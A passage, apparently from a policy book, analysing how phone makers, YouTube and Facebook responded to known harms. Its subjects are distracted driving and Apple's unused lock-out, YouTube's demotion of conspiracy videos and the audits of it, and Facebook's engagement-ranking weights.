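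The figure of 6.5 is too high because some people weren't driving at that time the day before. Their share was 35% in a pilot survey, so Redelmeier and Tibshirani multiplied 6.5 by 0.65. This gave a relative risk of 4.3 (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 6.5), similar to the risk of driving with a blood alcohol level at the legal limit.

The design can't rule out causes that change from day to day, such as stress, which might make someone both phone more and drive worse. The study also excluded collisions with injuries, so it did not establish how much phones raise the risk of death. Still, the relative risk was 4.8 for calls within five minutes of the collision and 1.3 for calls more than fifteen minutes before it, as one would expect if the calls themselves were distracting drivers.

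Hands-free phones, the easiest engineering fix, were no safer. Their relative risk was 5.9, compared with 3.9 for hand-held phones, but only 41 drivers had used a hands-free phone just before the collision, so the difference could easily be chance. Redelmeier and Tibshirani suggested that the collisions resulted from limits on drivers' attention rather than their dexterity. Simulator experiments support this explanation, since people talking on a hands-free phone react more slowly even with both hands on the wheel. The National Safety Council, an American non-profit, concludes in *Distracted Driving* that hands-free calls have little or no safety advantage.

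### What the death figures leave out

*Distracted Driving in 2024* (2026) gives the latest national figures from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for road safety. In 2024, 3,208 people died in American crashes that involved a distracted driver, including 437 in crashes where a driver was using a phone. The number of deaths in phone-related crashes has barely changed since 2013, when it was 455.

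These counts are almost certainly too low. They come from police reports, and an officer often has only the surviving driver's word about what happened. Few drivers volunteer that they were texting, and if the driver died, there may be no witness. Some states' report forms have no field for distraction, and states are slow to update them as technology changes.

Researchers get much larger numbers when they record people's ordinary driving and estimate how often distraction contributes to crashes. NHTSA reports one such estimate of 10,546 deaths from all kinds of distraction in 2019, more than three times the police count for 2024. NHTSA's *Driver Electronic Device Use in 2024* (2026) cites studies estimating that phones alone cause about 6% of all crashes, whereas police reports mention phones in about 1%. These estimates extrapolate from the recorded drivers, so the true number of deaths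 from phone use is uncertain, but it seems to be at least several hundred a year.

Drivers have also changed how they use phones. NHTSA observers watch drivers stopped at junctions in daylight. Between 2015 and 2024, the share holding a phone to their ear fell from 3.8% to 1.9%, while the share visibly handling a device rose from 2.2% to 4.5%. Much of that rise came in a single year, from 3.0% in 2023, so it may partly reflect chance or a change in how observers worked. Among drivers aged 16 to 24, the figure reached 8.7%, the highest since NHTSA began collecting it in 2005. Newer phones gave people more reasons to look at a screen, so in this respect later generations probably made the problem worse.

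Much of this harm falls on people outside the distracted driver's vehicle. Of the 3,208 people killed in crashes involving distracted drivers in 2024, 1,495 (47%) were in other vehicles, on foot or on bicycles. That proportion covers every kind of distraction, but there is no obvious reason why it should be much lower for phones.

### The fix that Apple patented

Apple applied for a patent on a driver lock-out in December 2008, a year and a half after it launched the iPhone. The application described texting while driving as "a major concern" and proposed disabling texting and other functions while someone was driving. The patent office granted the patent in April 2014. Apple released the iPhone 6 Plus that September without the lock-out.

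Others had asked for something similar in the meantime. In 2011 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but can only make recommendations, wrote to the industry asking for features that would disable portable devices within the driver's reach while a vehicle was moving.

Apple introduced a driving mode in autumn 2017, with iOS 11. IIHS's *Modest use for iPhone 'Do Not Disturb' blocker* (2019) reports that the mode silenced notifications and sent automatic replies to text messages when the phone detected driving. Navigation and hands-free calls still worked, and anyone could override the mode by tapping "I'm not driving". Owners who installed the update saw a prompt to turn the mode on while driving or choose "not now". Those who chose "not now" had to switch it on manually before each drive.

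The iPhone's Do Not Disturb While Driving mode was a user tool rather than a default setting, so it protected only drivers who found it and switched it on. In early 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety surveyed 800 drivers, half of whom had compatible iPhones. Reagan and Cicchino (2020), in *Do Not Disturb While Driving*, reported that only 20.5% of those iPhone owners had set the mode to activate automatically.

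The mode seems to help people who use it. Anderson, Young and colleagues observed volunteers on the road and found that the odds of a phone task were 41% lower once the mode was active (*Increasing the Use of Smartphone-Limiting Technology to Combat Distracted Driving*, 2025). They did not measure crashes. Volunteers were also slightly more likely to tap their phones after training in how to use the mode, possibly because they had to tap to dismiss it.

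However, so few people use it that its effect on the roads must be small. Anderson and colleagues cite survey evidence that the 20.5% used the mode on only about a quarter of their trips, which works out to about 5% of all trips by owners of compatible iPhones. If phone use fell by 41% on those trips and did not change on the rest, it would fall by about 2% overall. This rough estimate combines figures from two different groups of drivers, but even a reduction two or three times as large would leave most phone use while driving in place.

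Use has grown somewhat since then. In a 2025 survey by Cambridge Mobile Telematics, which sells driver-monitoring technology, 29% of drivers said they frequently used a driving mode. But the share who never or rarely used one also rose, from 21% to 30%, according to Insurify's *More Drivers Using Do Not Disturb Phone Feature, Research Shows*. People may also exaggerate their good habits in such surveys.

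Many drivers who don't use driving mode haven't rejected it. In a survey of 300 drivers by Anderson and colleagues, 32% of those who had never used a driving mode didn't know about it, and 60% of former users said they forgot to turn it on. The most common reason for avoiding it was wanting music and navigation, which the mode allows. If the mode were on by default, drivers wouldn't need to know about it or remember to turn it on.

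In 2020, the NTSB called on phone makers to disable distracting functions in moving vehicles, after an Apple engineer died in a Tesla that was steering itself while he was distracted by a game on his phone. NTSB's *Distracted Driving* recommends a mechanism that still allows emergency use, is installed "as a default setting on all new devices", and is added to existing phones through major software updates. KQED reported that the board's chairman complained that nobody had acted on its earlier request. This was a little unfair to Apple, which had built a driving mode, but no maker had made such a mode the default.

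Five years later, nine major manufacturers had still not followed the recommendation, according to Streetsblog USA's *What Will It Take to Automatically Brick Drivers' Cell Phones* (2025). By then the NTSB (2025) had investigated another death. A teenager in Wisconsin was texting at the wheel when his pickup truck struck and killed a 13-year-old girl waiting to board her school bus. The board repeated its recommendation to phone makers.

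### Bans and unfinished guidelines

Governments have mostly regulated drivers. By July 2025, 31 states had banned hand-held phone use while driving, and every state except Montana had banned texting while driving, according to the NTSB's *Safety Alert to U.S. Drivers*.

The bans may have reduced some kinds of phone use. In 2024, NHTSA observed 4.1% of drivers handling a device in states that banned hand-held use, compared with 5.2% in other states. The figures for holding a phone to the ear were 1.7% and 2.4%. But the margins of error for handling a device overlap, and states that pass bans may already have had more cautious drivers. The observed rate also rose in both groups from 2023 to 2024, so the bans did not prevent the increase. Most bans leave hands-free calls legal, although Redelmeier and Tibshirani had already said their data did not support that policy.

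Federal regulators have done less about the phones themselves. In 2013 NHTSA issued guidelines for screens and controls built into cars. In December 2016 it proposed a second set for portable devices, including a driver mode that would simplify or restrict what a driver could do on the device (NHTSA, 2016). These guidelines would have been voluntary, but in February 2017 the Consumer Technology Association, the industry's trade group, asked the new Trump administration to review them (CTA, 2017). NHTSA had not finished them by 2025, when the NTSB asked it to develop new ones.

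For hearing-aid interference, Congress had written a law that named the harm, set conditions for lifting the exemption and gave the FCC power to enforce the result. Engineers could also test a phone model for interference in a laboratory. Distraction, by contrast, depends on how the driver behaves, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* predicts that regulators will control this kind of harm badly.

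### Modisette v. Apple

A lawsuit could have pushed Apple to act where regulators had not. On Christmas Eve 2014, Garrett Wilhelm was using FaceTime, Apple's video-call app, on an iPhone 6 Plus while driving on a Texas highway. He crashed into the Modisette family's car, which had stopped because of police activity ahead. The crash killed five-year-old Moriah Modisette and seriously injured her parents and sister. The family sued Apple for failing to install the lock-out it had patented.

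The family lost in 2018, when the California Court of Appeal ruled for Apple in *Modisette v. Apple Inc*. There had been no trial, so the judges assumed that the facts the family alleged were true. They accepted that the crash would not have happened if the phone had had a lock-out, which made the missing lock-out a "but-for" cause. The police activity that stopped the traffic was also a but-for cause, and nobody would hold the police responsible. The law also requires a proximate cause, one close enough to the injury to justify making the defendant pay. The judges held that the driver, Wilhelm, caused the injuries when he chose to take his attention off the road, and that Apple's design "simply made Wilhelm's use of the phone while driving possible".

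The court rejected the family's negligence claims on related grounds, holding that Apple owed them no duty of care. The judges agreed that such accidents were foreseeable and that the aim of preventing future harm favoured the family. But they gave more weight to the loose connection between the phone's design and the crash, and to the burden that a duty would place on manufacturers and the public. California law allowed some phone use at the wheel, including hands-free calls and single taps on a mounted phone, and a duty to lock drivers out might have prevented these legal uses.

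The family also wanted to cite the driving mode that Apple had introduced in 2017. The court refused because it had already assumed that Apple had the technology in 2014. Refusing such evidence is probably good for safety, as companies would be reluctant to improve their products if each improvement became evidence against the previous model. But the decision also meant that Apple could leave the mode off by default without much fear of similar claims in California. Courts elsewhere had reached similar conclusions, including a federal court in Texas in another case against Apple.

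### Is it the phone's fault?

The best argument for the manufacturers is that drivers are responsible for their own driving. Redelmeier and Tibshirani, whose research was central to establishing the danger, warned against reading their results as proof that phones are harmful and that governments should restrict them. Food, make-up and conversation also distract drivers, and nobody expects restaurants to stop customers from eating while driving. Phones also have safety benefits. In the Toronto study, 39% of the drivers called emergency services after their collision.

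All of this is a reasonable account of blame, but it doesn't settle whether manufacturers should change the phone, because a driver can be fully responsible for a crash that a cheap design change would have prevented. Unlike a sandwich, a phone can detect that it is in a moving car. The pedestrian whom a distracted driver hits also had no say in the driver's behavior.

A more practical difficulty is that locking phones whenever they move at driving speed would also lock out passengers in cars, buses and trains. Apple told the NTSB that there was no reliable way to tell whether the person using a phone was the driver. Streetsblog USA replies that insurance apps already do this by detecting small differences in how drivers and passengers handle their phones. But insurers can tolerate errors that average out over hundreds of trips, while a lock-out has to identify the driver correctly during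 each trip. NHTSA's 2016 proposal had the same problem, because its driver mode was meant to stay off for passengers.

Apple's objection is therefore a good argument against a lock-out that nobody can override, but a much weaker one against turning on the existing mode by default, because a passenger could dismiss it with the "I'm not driving" button. Drivers determined to text could press the button too, but the default would help those who forget to turn the mode on or have never heard of it, and the surveys suggest there are many of them. Apple or Google could measure the benefit by turning the mode on for a random half of new phones and comparing how much the two groups use their phones while driving.

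## YouTube's recommendation of conspiracy videos

YouTube can change its recommendations for everyone at once, whereas Apple's driving mode protected only the drivers who switched it on. YouTube's recommender system fills the homepage and the "up next" list beside each video, and YouTube reports that these suggestions lead to more viewing than search or channel subscriptions. YouTube is therefore a good case for examining whether harms are easier to correct in software than in phones.

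YouTube has changed the main goal of its recommendation system twice. In 2019 it also began to override that goal for a class of videos that includes conspiracy theories. Recommendations of those videos then fell substantially, but partly rebounded within a year.

### From clicks to viewing time to surveys

YouTube's early recommendations favoured videos that attracted clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. Someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match might click on one video after another and find only fans talking about it. In March 2012 YouTube began to favour suggested videos that kept people watching, and it later did the same for search. It counted viewing across the whole visit, so a video also ranked higher if people went on to watch others.

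This seems to have worked against clickbait. Views fell by 20% immediately, while total viewing time rose. YouTube argued at the time that more viewing was a sign of happier viewers and would bring video makers more revenue. The company set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day and reached it in October 2016, according to *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, a Bloomberg investigation, syndicated in the Daily Herald, that drew on conversations with more than twenty current and recent employees.

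Viewing time counts against clickbait, because disappointed viewers leave within seconds, but not against a long film about a secret government plot if the viewer believes it and isn't disappointed. That viewer may want another. Bergen and Shaw (2019) reported in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* that critics inside and outside the company thought the new goal rewarded outlandish and offensive videos.

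YouTube disputes this. It says it has seen no evidence that such videos are more engaging on average, and it reports that viewing time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when it demoted tabloid-style videos. But the system chooses videos for individuals, so an average over all viewers doesn't settle the question. A video that bores most people can still do well if the system shows it to the few it absorbs. However, ranking by clicks might have promoted the same videos. The fix for clickbait plausibly made the conspiracy problem worse, but nobody has published an experiment that would prove it.

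In 2016 YouTube changed its recommendations again, to "focus on satisfaction". It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts their time as valuable only if they give four or five. Most people never answer, so a model trained on the ratings predicts how everyone else would have rated the video. YouTube keeps some ratings out of the training data to check the predictions.

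Surveys can identify videos that people regret watching, but they are much less useful against conspiracy videos, because viewers often like them. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, told Bergen and Shaw about a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy. Its five latest videos had more than thirty times as many "likes" as "dislikes". YouTube concedes that a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. Surveys of viewers also miss harm to other people. If a parent gives five stars to a video against vaccination and a child at the same school later catches measles, the survey records only the parent's rating.

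Viewers can reject individual recommendations, but this control is weak too. The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for a healthier internet, tested YouTube's controls with volunteers, who still received many recommendations similar to videos they had rejected.

### The change of January 2019

YouTube first responded to conspiracy theories in 2018, when it began placing short text boxes below videos on subjects such as the moon landing. The boxes linked to Wikipedia and other sources but did not affect which videos the system recommended.

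On January 25, 2019, YouTube announced that it would reduce recommendations of "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules, and of videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were miracle cures, claims that the Earth is flat, and blatant falsehoods about the attacks of September 11, 2001. The change covered less than 1% of the videos on the site and began in the United States. The videos stayed on the site and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers.

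To find these videos, human evaluators rate a sample. Each video gets up to nine opinions, and doctors judge specific medical claims. A model trained on these ratings then predicts ratings for the rest of the site. The system demotes any video the model classes as borderline, even if viewers watch it for a long time and rate it highly. YouTube had therefore decided to override viewers' wishes in some cases, having found no measure of those wishes that would sort good information from bad.

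YouTube soon reported that people were watching far less of these videos through recommendations. *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019) reported that American views from recommendations had fallen by more than 50%. In December 2019, *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported that viewing time from recommendations to people who did not subscribe to the channel had fallen by an average of 70% between January and a four-week period in September and October.

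The 70% figure covers total viewing time rather than a rate per user. But YouTube alone decided which videos counted, and it gave the percentage without the number of hours. It later set a target of keeping views of borderline videos that came from recommendations below 0.5% of all views. If the same share applied to viewing time, 0.5% of a billion hours a day would still be five million hours.

### What outsiders measured

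*A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020) is the best independent comparison of the system before and after the change. Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, had already given journalists data unfavorable to the company. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, the researchers' program collected the 20 recommendations that followed the latest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels. They kept the 1,000 most recommended videos each day, and a classifier used each video's text and comments to estimate whether it promoted a conspiracy theory. In tests, 78% of the videos the classifier flagged were conspiratorial, and it flagged 86% of the conspiratorial videos.

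The conspiratorial share of recommendations peaked at almost 10% in late 2018 and briefly fell to 3% around the start of June 2019, which was mostly consistent with YouTube's claims. The researchers also calculated a share that gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos, since more people would see them. This weighted share was lowest in May 2019 and then climbed steadily. By February 2020 it was only 40% below its level at the time of the announcement.

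Conspiratorial recommendations were unusually high in late 2018, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. But the pattern across channels suggests YouTube intervened. Ten channels supplied more than 20% of conspiratorial recommendations before April 2019 and less than 0.5% afterwards. The combined share from five other channels, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from less than 0.5% to 25%. Most of these five mixed conspiratorial videos with ordinary ones.

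The results also varied by subject. Faddoul and colleagues found that YouTube recommended few conspiracy videos about the three subjects it had named in its announcement, and none about the coronavirus. But it still recommended videos promoting QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a hidden cabal in the American government. The researchers concluded that what YouTube demotes depends more on policy than on technology. They suggested three possible reasons for the rebound, though their data cannot distinguish between them: video makers learned to evade the system, YouTube automated work that people had been doing by hand, or it relaxed its criteria after engagement fell.

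A demoted video can still spread through links on other sites. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2020) examined links to YouTube on Twitter and Reddit over the eight months around the announcement, and compared them with a forecast based on the earlier trend. Links to the conspiracy videos that Faddoul and colleagues had identified declined on both sites, as did links to a network of politically extreme channels. Links to mainstream news increased, so people had not stopped sharing YouTube videos in general. However, links to channels that specialise in conspiracy theories rose on Reddit. Perhaps these channels' less blatant videos took the place of the demoted ones, much as the five rising channels did within YouTube.

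A later audit found no clear improvement. In March 2021, Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021), in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, repeated parts of a mid-2019 audit by Hussein and colleagues. In each of 50 runs, a scripted account watched 40 videos promoting one of five conspiracy theories, then 40 debunking it. The researchers scored each recommended video 1 if it promoted misinformation, −1 if it debunked it and 0 if it did neither. After the conspiracy videos, the average score was −0.04, compared with −0.07 in 2019. The difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the overall difference in search results.

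Within that average, recommendations about the moon landing improved, from −0.08 to −0.32, but those about vaccines worsened, from −0.28 to about zero. Among the vaccine recommendations, the share of videos promoting misinformation rose from 1% to 8%, while the share debunking it fell from 29% to 9%. The pandemic had changed which vaccine videos people were uploading, so the software may not have been responsible. Once the scripted accounts watched debunking videos, their recommendations generally improved.

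*Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra, 2023) tested YouTube for election misinformation using real people's accounts. Before the 2022 midterm elections, 99 Americans installed a browser extension that ran 88 searches about the 2020 presidential election and followed the "up next" recommendations from 45 videos. For 84 of the 88 searches, the results leaned towards videos that opposed false claims of election fraud. The recommendations that followed videos supporting those claims still included a few similar ones. On average, the participants' accounts received no more misinformation than a private browsing window did.

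None of these audits could show what people would have watched if they had ignored the recommendations. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) tried to estimate this with scripted accounts that copied the viewing histories of 125 real people. Four accounts watched the same 60 videos from a person's history. One then watched the next 60 videos the person had chosen, while the other three picked from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the first one in the sidebar.

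On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The difference was small for centrists and largest for heavy viewers of far-right channels. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after roughly 30 videos, though a few remained on the homepage after 90. Earlier recommendations had probably influenced what the real people chose, so the comparison can't completely separate the effect of their tastes from that of the software.

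### Why these results can all be true

The audits had different starting points. Faddoul and colleagues began before the 2019 change and saw a large fall in conspiratorial recommendations. Tomlein and colleagues compared 2021 with mid-2019, when these recommendations were already near their lowest, so their result shows no further progress rather than a failure of the original change.

The studies also tested different viewers. Faddoul and colleagues collected the recommendations that YouTube gives someone with no viewing history, while Tomlein and colleagues' accounts had just watched 40 conspiracy videos. Conspiracy theories could become rare for the first kind of viewer and remain common for the second. Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured political partisanship rather than conspiracy theories, and compared it with each person's own choices. A recommender could offer far-right viewers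 milder videos than they would choose and still show them far more extreme material than most people see.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues believe it is impossible to run the same experiment on YouTube as it was in 2018. Outsiders never had the software, and even YouTube would need more than the old code, because the recommendations also depended on the videos then on the site, many of which are gone, and on the behaviour of the users the system was learning from. The 2023 results therefore can't show whether the recommender pushed many people towards extreme videos until YouTube fixed it, or never had much effect. YouTube could have gathered better evidence in 2019 by withholding the change from a random group of users, but the 70% figure it published only compares two dates.

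### Why YouTube acted

YouTube had kept racy and violent videos out of its recommendations since 2011, years before it used the same tool on conspiracy theories. In 2016 Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer at YouTube's owner, Google, proposed also keeping out videos that came close to breaking YouTube's rules. YouTube rejected the idea, then adopted a very similar policy in January 2019.

Other employees who raised concerns got a similarly discouraging answer, according to the Bloomberg investigation. One former executive said that lawyers had advised staff outside the moderation teams not to look for troubling videos, because knowing about them could weaken the company's legal position. If so, YouTube was discouraging the learning from real use that is supposed to justify iterative deployment. A spokeswoman denied that the company put engagement above everything else and said it had made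 more than 30 policy updates in 2018.

Outside pressure on YouTube grew between the rejection and the change. Advertisers began a boycott in March 2017, and YouTube removed advertising from videos it considered questionable. In February 2018, *Senator warns YouTube algorithm may be open to manipulation by 'bad actors'* (Lewis, 2018) described the Guardian's analysis of 8,000 videos that YouTube had recommended before the 2016 election. The analysis suggested that the system was six times more likely to recommend videos damaging to Hillary Clinton than ones damaging to Donald Trump.

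Google at first strongly disagreed with the findings. It became more conciliatory after the publication of letters from Mark Warner, a senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, questioning it about the algorithm. When YouTube learned that the Guardian was about to publish, it gave another newspaper an interview about its plans to tackle conspiracy theories. Kelleher (2019) pointed out in *Up Next* that the January 2019 announcement came a day after a critical BuzzFeed investigation. YouTube can't have designed the change in a day, but the article may have affected the timing of the announcement.

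No law or court ruling required the change. The most likely causes are the risk of losing advertisers and the threat of regulation, both of which press coverage increased. In 2021 YouTube argued that borderline videos cost it money because many advertisers refuse to appear beside them. That is probably true, but the company had the same incentive during the 2017 boycott and took almost two more years to act.

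### Reversals after 2019

By 2025, YouTube also faced political pressure to loosen its moderation. That September, lawyers for Alphabet, the parent company of Google and YouTube, answered subpoenas from the Republican-controlled House Judiciary Committee. They wrote that creators could apply to return if YouTube had banned them for repeatedly breaking Covid-19 and election rules that were "no longer in effect" (quoted in MLex's *Google to reinstate YouTube accounts banned over Covid, US election claims* (2025)). Newser's *YouTube Promises Republicans It Will Restore Banned Accounts* (2025) described a wider easing of the company's moderation standards.

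These decisions concern what YouTube removes. It could restore a channel and still decline to recommend its videos, so the letter doesn't show that the 2019 change has ended. But Juneja and colleagues tested YouTube while it had a policy of removing false claims about the 2020 election, so their fairly reassuring results may no longer apply.

YouTube still uses recommendations to limit what people see. *YouTube says Shorts recommendations won't surface unoriginal content* (Romero, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company said it would stop recommending unoriginal Shorts, its short videos. Its enforcement against misinformation looks weaker. Science Feedback's *YouTube and TikTok rarely act on climate misinformation* describes a 2026 test in which two fact-checking organisations reported more than 300 videos in French and Spanish to YouTube and TikTok. YouTube never responded to the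 reports. The test examined how the companies handle complaints, so it can't show how often YouTube recommends such videos.

The five-part record for this case is as follows:

1. **First public evidence:** Chaslot published an analysis of YouTube's promotion of false stories in 2017, and the Guardian's investigation followed in February 2018.
2. **First fix:** The text boxes came in 2018. The first change to recommendations came in January 2019, about two years after the first evidence and more than two years after Zunger's proposal.
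3. **Measured change:** Recommendations of conspiracy videos fell by about two-thirds from their peak. The fall was smaller, about 40% by early 2020, after weighting for popularity.
4. **Pressure:** Advertisers and the threat of regulation probably mattered most. Engineers had proposed the solution but could not get it adopted.
5. **Whether it lasted:** It lasted in part until early 2020. The evidence since then does not establish whether the remaining improvement survived the change in political pressure.

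## Engagement ranking on Facebook and X

YouTube reduced its recommendations of conspiracy videos by making an exception to its ranking goal, while on Facebook the goal itself caused the problem. In January 2018, Facebook changed the goal it used to rank posts in its News Feed, the stream users see when they open the site. The company presented the change as a fix for an unhealthy product, but its own staff soon warned that the new ranking rewarded anger.

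### How the weights work

Engagement ranking orders posts by the response they are likely to get. The software predicts how people will react to each post, multiplies each kind of predicted reaction by a weight, and adds the results to get a score. The post with the highest score goes to the top of the feed. Engineers choose the weights, and changing one can reverse the order of two posts.

Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported some of Facebook's weights from leaked documents. Its 2018 points system gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and 30 for a significant comment, with multipliers that depended on how the people involved were connected. Leaving out the multipliers, here are the scores of two invented posts:

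| Post | Likes | Angry reactions | Comments | Score if anger counts 5 | Score if anger counts 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 120 | 0 | 2 | 180 | 180 |
| Political attack | 40 | 30 | 2 | 250 | 100 |

The attack ranks first as long as an angry reaction is worth more than about 2.7 likes. Cutting the weight from five to four would leave the order unchanged, while cutting it to zero would put the photo first. But a weight of zero only helps when people express anger with an emoji. If the attack drew five comments instead of two, it would score 190 and rank first even if angry reactions counted for nothing.

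### The 2018 change

Facebook spent much of 2017 defending itself over Russian interference in the 2016 US presidential election. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then announced that the feed would favour interaction between friends and family over videos and articles that people consumed passively. Research had linked passive consumption to lower well-being. The company called its new goal "meaningful social interactions". People spent less time on Facebook as a result, as Zuckerberg had expected.

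The documents also show a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. Tests in August 2018 indicated that the new ranking had slowed the decline in comments. The two motives are compatible, since people may well stop using a product that makes them unhappy.

According to one memo, posts from close connections were more trustworthy and users found them more meaningful. But the formula also gave a lot of points to comments and reshares, and people comment a lot when they are annoyed. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about one of his company's hits, a list that mocked white people. It had attracted 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while articles on self-care and animals drew few readers.

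Peretti had a financial interest in the formula, but Facebook's data scientists came to a similar conclusion. They found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage and sensationalism, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. Parties have a reason to blame Facebook for their own negativity, so this isn't strong evidence by itself. However, Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints in Spain, Taiwan and India, and many users said in company surveys that their feeds had got worse.

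Facebook staff had said that the ranking formula made political posts angrier. A company spokesman responded that partisan divisions had been growing since long before Facebook existed. That is a fair reply to the broader claim that the formula divided America, but it doesn't address what the staff had said.

Staff also proposed solutions. In April 2019 one data scientist suggested limiting posts that reach people through chains of reshares when those people are neither friends nor followers of the original author. In spring 2020 Facebook stopped boosting posts likely to attract comments and reshares further down the chain, but mostly only for civic and health information. Early tests had shown that this reduced the spread of false content. Zuckerberg was willing to test a wider change, but according to an internal memo he would not launch it if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions,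 the measure that had caused the problem. Facebook did not announce wider tests for political posts until August 2021, almost three years after Peretti's complaint.

### The angry reaction

In 2017 Facebook began to count each of its five new emoji reactions as five likes. Merrill and Oremus (2021) traced what happened next in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, using documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had given to Congress and the financial regulator. One staff member warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam and abuse.

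Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the newspaper's emphasis on anger, because Facebook had given "love", "haha", "wow" and "sad" the same weight as anger. The objection is reasonable, since a 2020 document put angry reactions at 429 million a week and "love" reactions at 11 billion. At five points each, anger would have contributed about 2.1 billion points a week and love 55 billion.

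Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news, so giving those reactions extra weight in the ranking helped spread harmful posts. The company had already lowered the weight of all five reactions from five likes to four in 2018. In 2019 staff proposed lowering it much further for the reactions most common on harmful posts, but the company dropped the plan at the last minute because it did not want to distinguish between emotions. In 2020 it cut the weight of all the reactions to one and a half likes, and that September it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero.

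Company data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before. Facebook had put off this fix for about a year. The published accounts don't say how large the improvement was, and Facebook adjusted several other weights at about the same time, so the change to the angry reaction's weight may not explain all of it.

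Another fault had weakened the company's existing protections. When the software classified a post as harmful, it could cut the post's score in half. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Halving a score of a billion still left it easily high enough to put the post at the top of the feed.

### Emergency measures and 321 policy changes

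From around the start of November 2020, Facebook introduced 63 temporary changes to the feed, which it called "break-glass" measures, to make untrustworthy news less visible after the presidential election. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) examined their likely effect using Facebook's data on views of news links. The share of views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% between election day and March 8, 2021. False claims about the election were probably also spreading faster than usual, so the measures may have had a larger effect than the 24% fall.

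Facebook's 63 measures did not last. Haugen, cited in *The Problem of Platform Self-control*, says Facebook removed its protections before the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021 and restored them only afterwards. Merrill and Oremus add that one restored measure capped the weight on live video at 60 times the normal level, down from as much as 600 times. Bagchi and colleagues' data show low exposure to untrustworthy news until March, so Facebook probably kept some of the measures in place throughout. The public still doesn't know when most of them began and ended. Some employees have said that the company finally dropped the measures in the interest of growth.

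Decode Democracy's *All Change, No Fix* (2021) counted 321 policy changes at nine platforms between August 2019 and January 22, 2021, or about 18 a month. Facebook made 110 of them. More than a third of the changes concerned elections and other civic matters, and many came after a crisis had begun. For example, Facebook did not ban false claims about coronavirus vaccines until December 2020, less than two weeks before the first Americans received one.

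The count of 321 policy changes is a poor measure of harm. Facebook banned advertisements for hand sanitiser in March 2020 and lifted the ban in August. Both decisions count as policy changes, so a company that repeatedly reverses its rules will record more changes than one that gets a rule right the first time. A company may also fail to enforce a rule. Decode Democracy cites research by the campaign group Avaaz, which found that Facebook failed to label 60% of the leading false posts about two Senate elections in Georgia, although fact-checkers had already identified the claims as false.

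Decode Democracy, which campaigns for stronger laws, concluded that the platforms had largely failed. Its evidence that they were slow is stronger than its evidence that they failed. For example, it reports that videos with false election claims received 137 million views on YouTube in one week, but nobody knows how many they would have received under the old rules. The best-documented corrections of the period were changes to numbers in the ranking software, which the public learned about mainly from leaks.

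### What the 2020 experiments found

During the same election, academics worked with researchers at Facebook's parent company, now Meta, to test the effect of removing engagement ranking. They recruited more than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users for *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023). For three months from September 24, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual feed.

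Participants with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time each day than those with the usual feed. The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) reports that the chronological group spent 37% more time than the average American user, compared with 73% more for the group with the usual feed. On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced uncivil posts, which made up about 3.2% of the usual feed, by 43%. But it increased content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8%, from 2.6% of the feed to about 4.4%.

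These opposite results make sense if the usual feed promoted posts that got a response, which favoured rudeness, but also demoted sources that Facebook distrusted. A chronological feed would remove both effects.

None of this measurably changed people's political views. After three months, the two groups had similar levels of political knowledge and of affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Two companion experiments also found no effect on attitudes. One removed reshared posts, which cut exposure to untrustworthy sources by 30.6% but also left people knowing less about the news. The other, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users.

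Bagchi and colleagues objected that Facebook had introduced its 63 emergency measures while the main experiment was running. The comparison group therefore saw an unusually clean feed for much of the study. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that another ranking system might have produced different results, but their paper did not report that Facebook had changed its system during the experiment.

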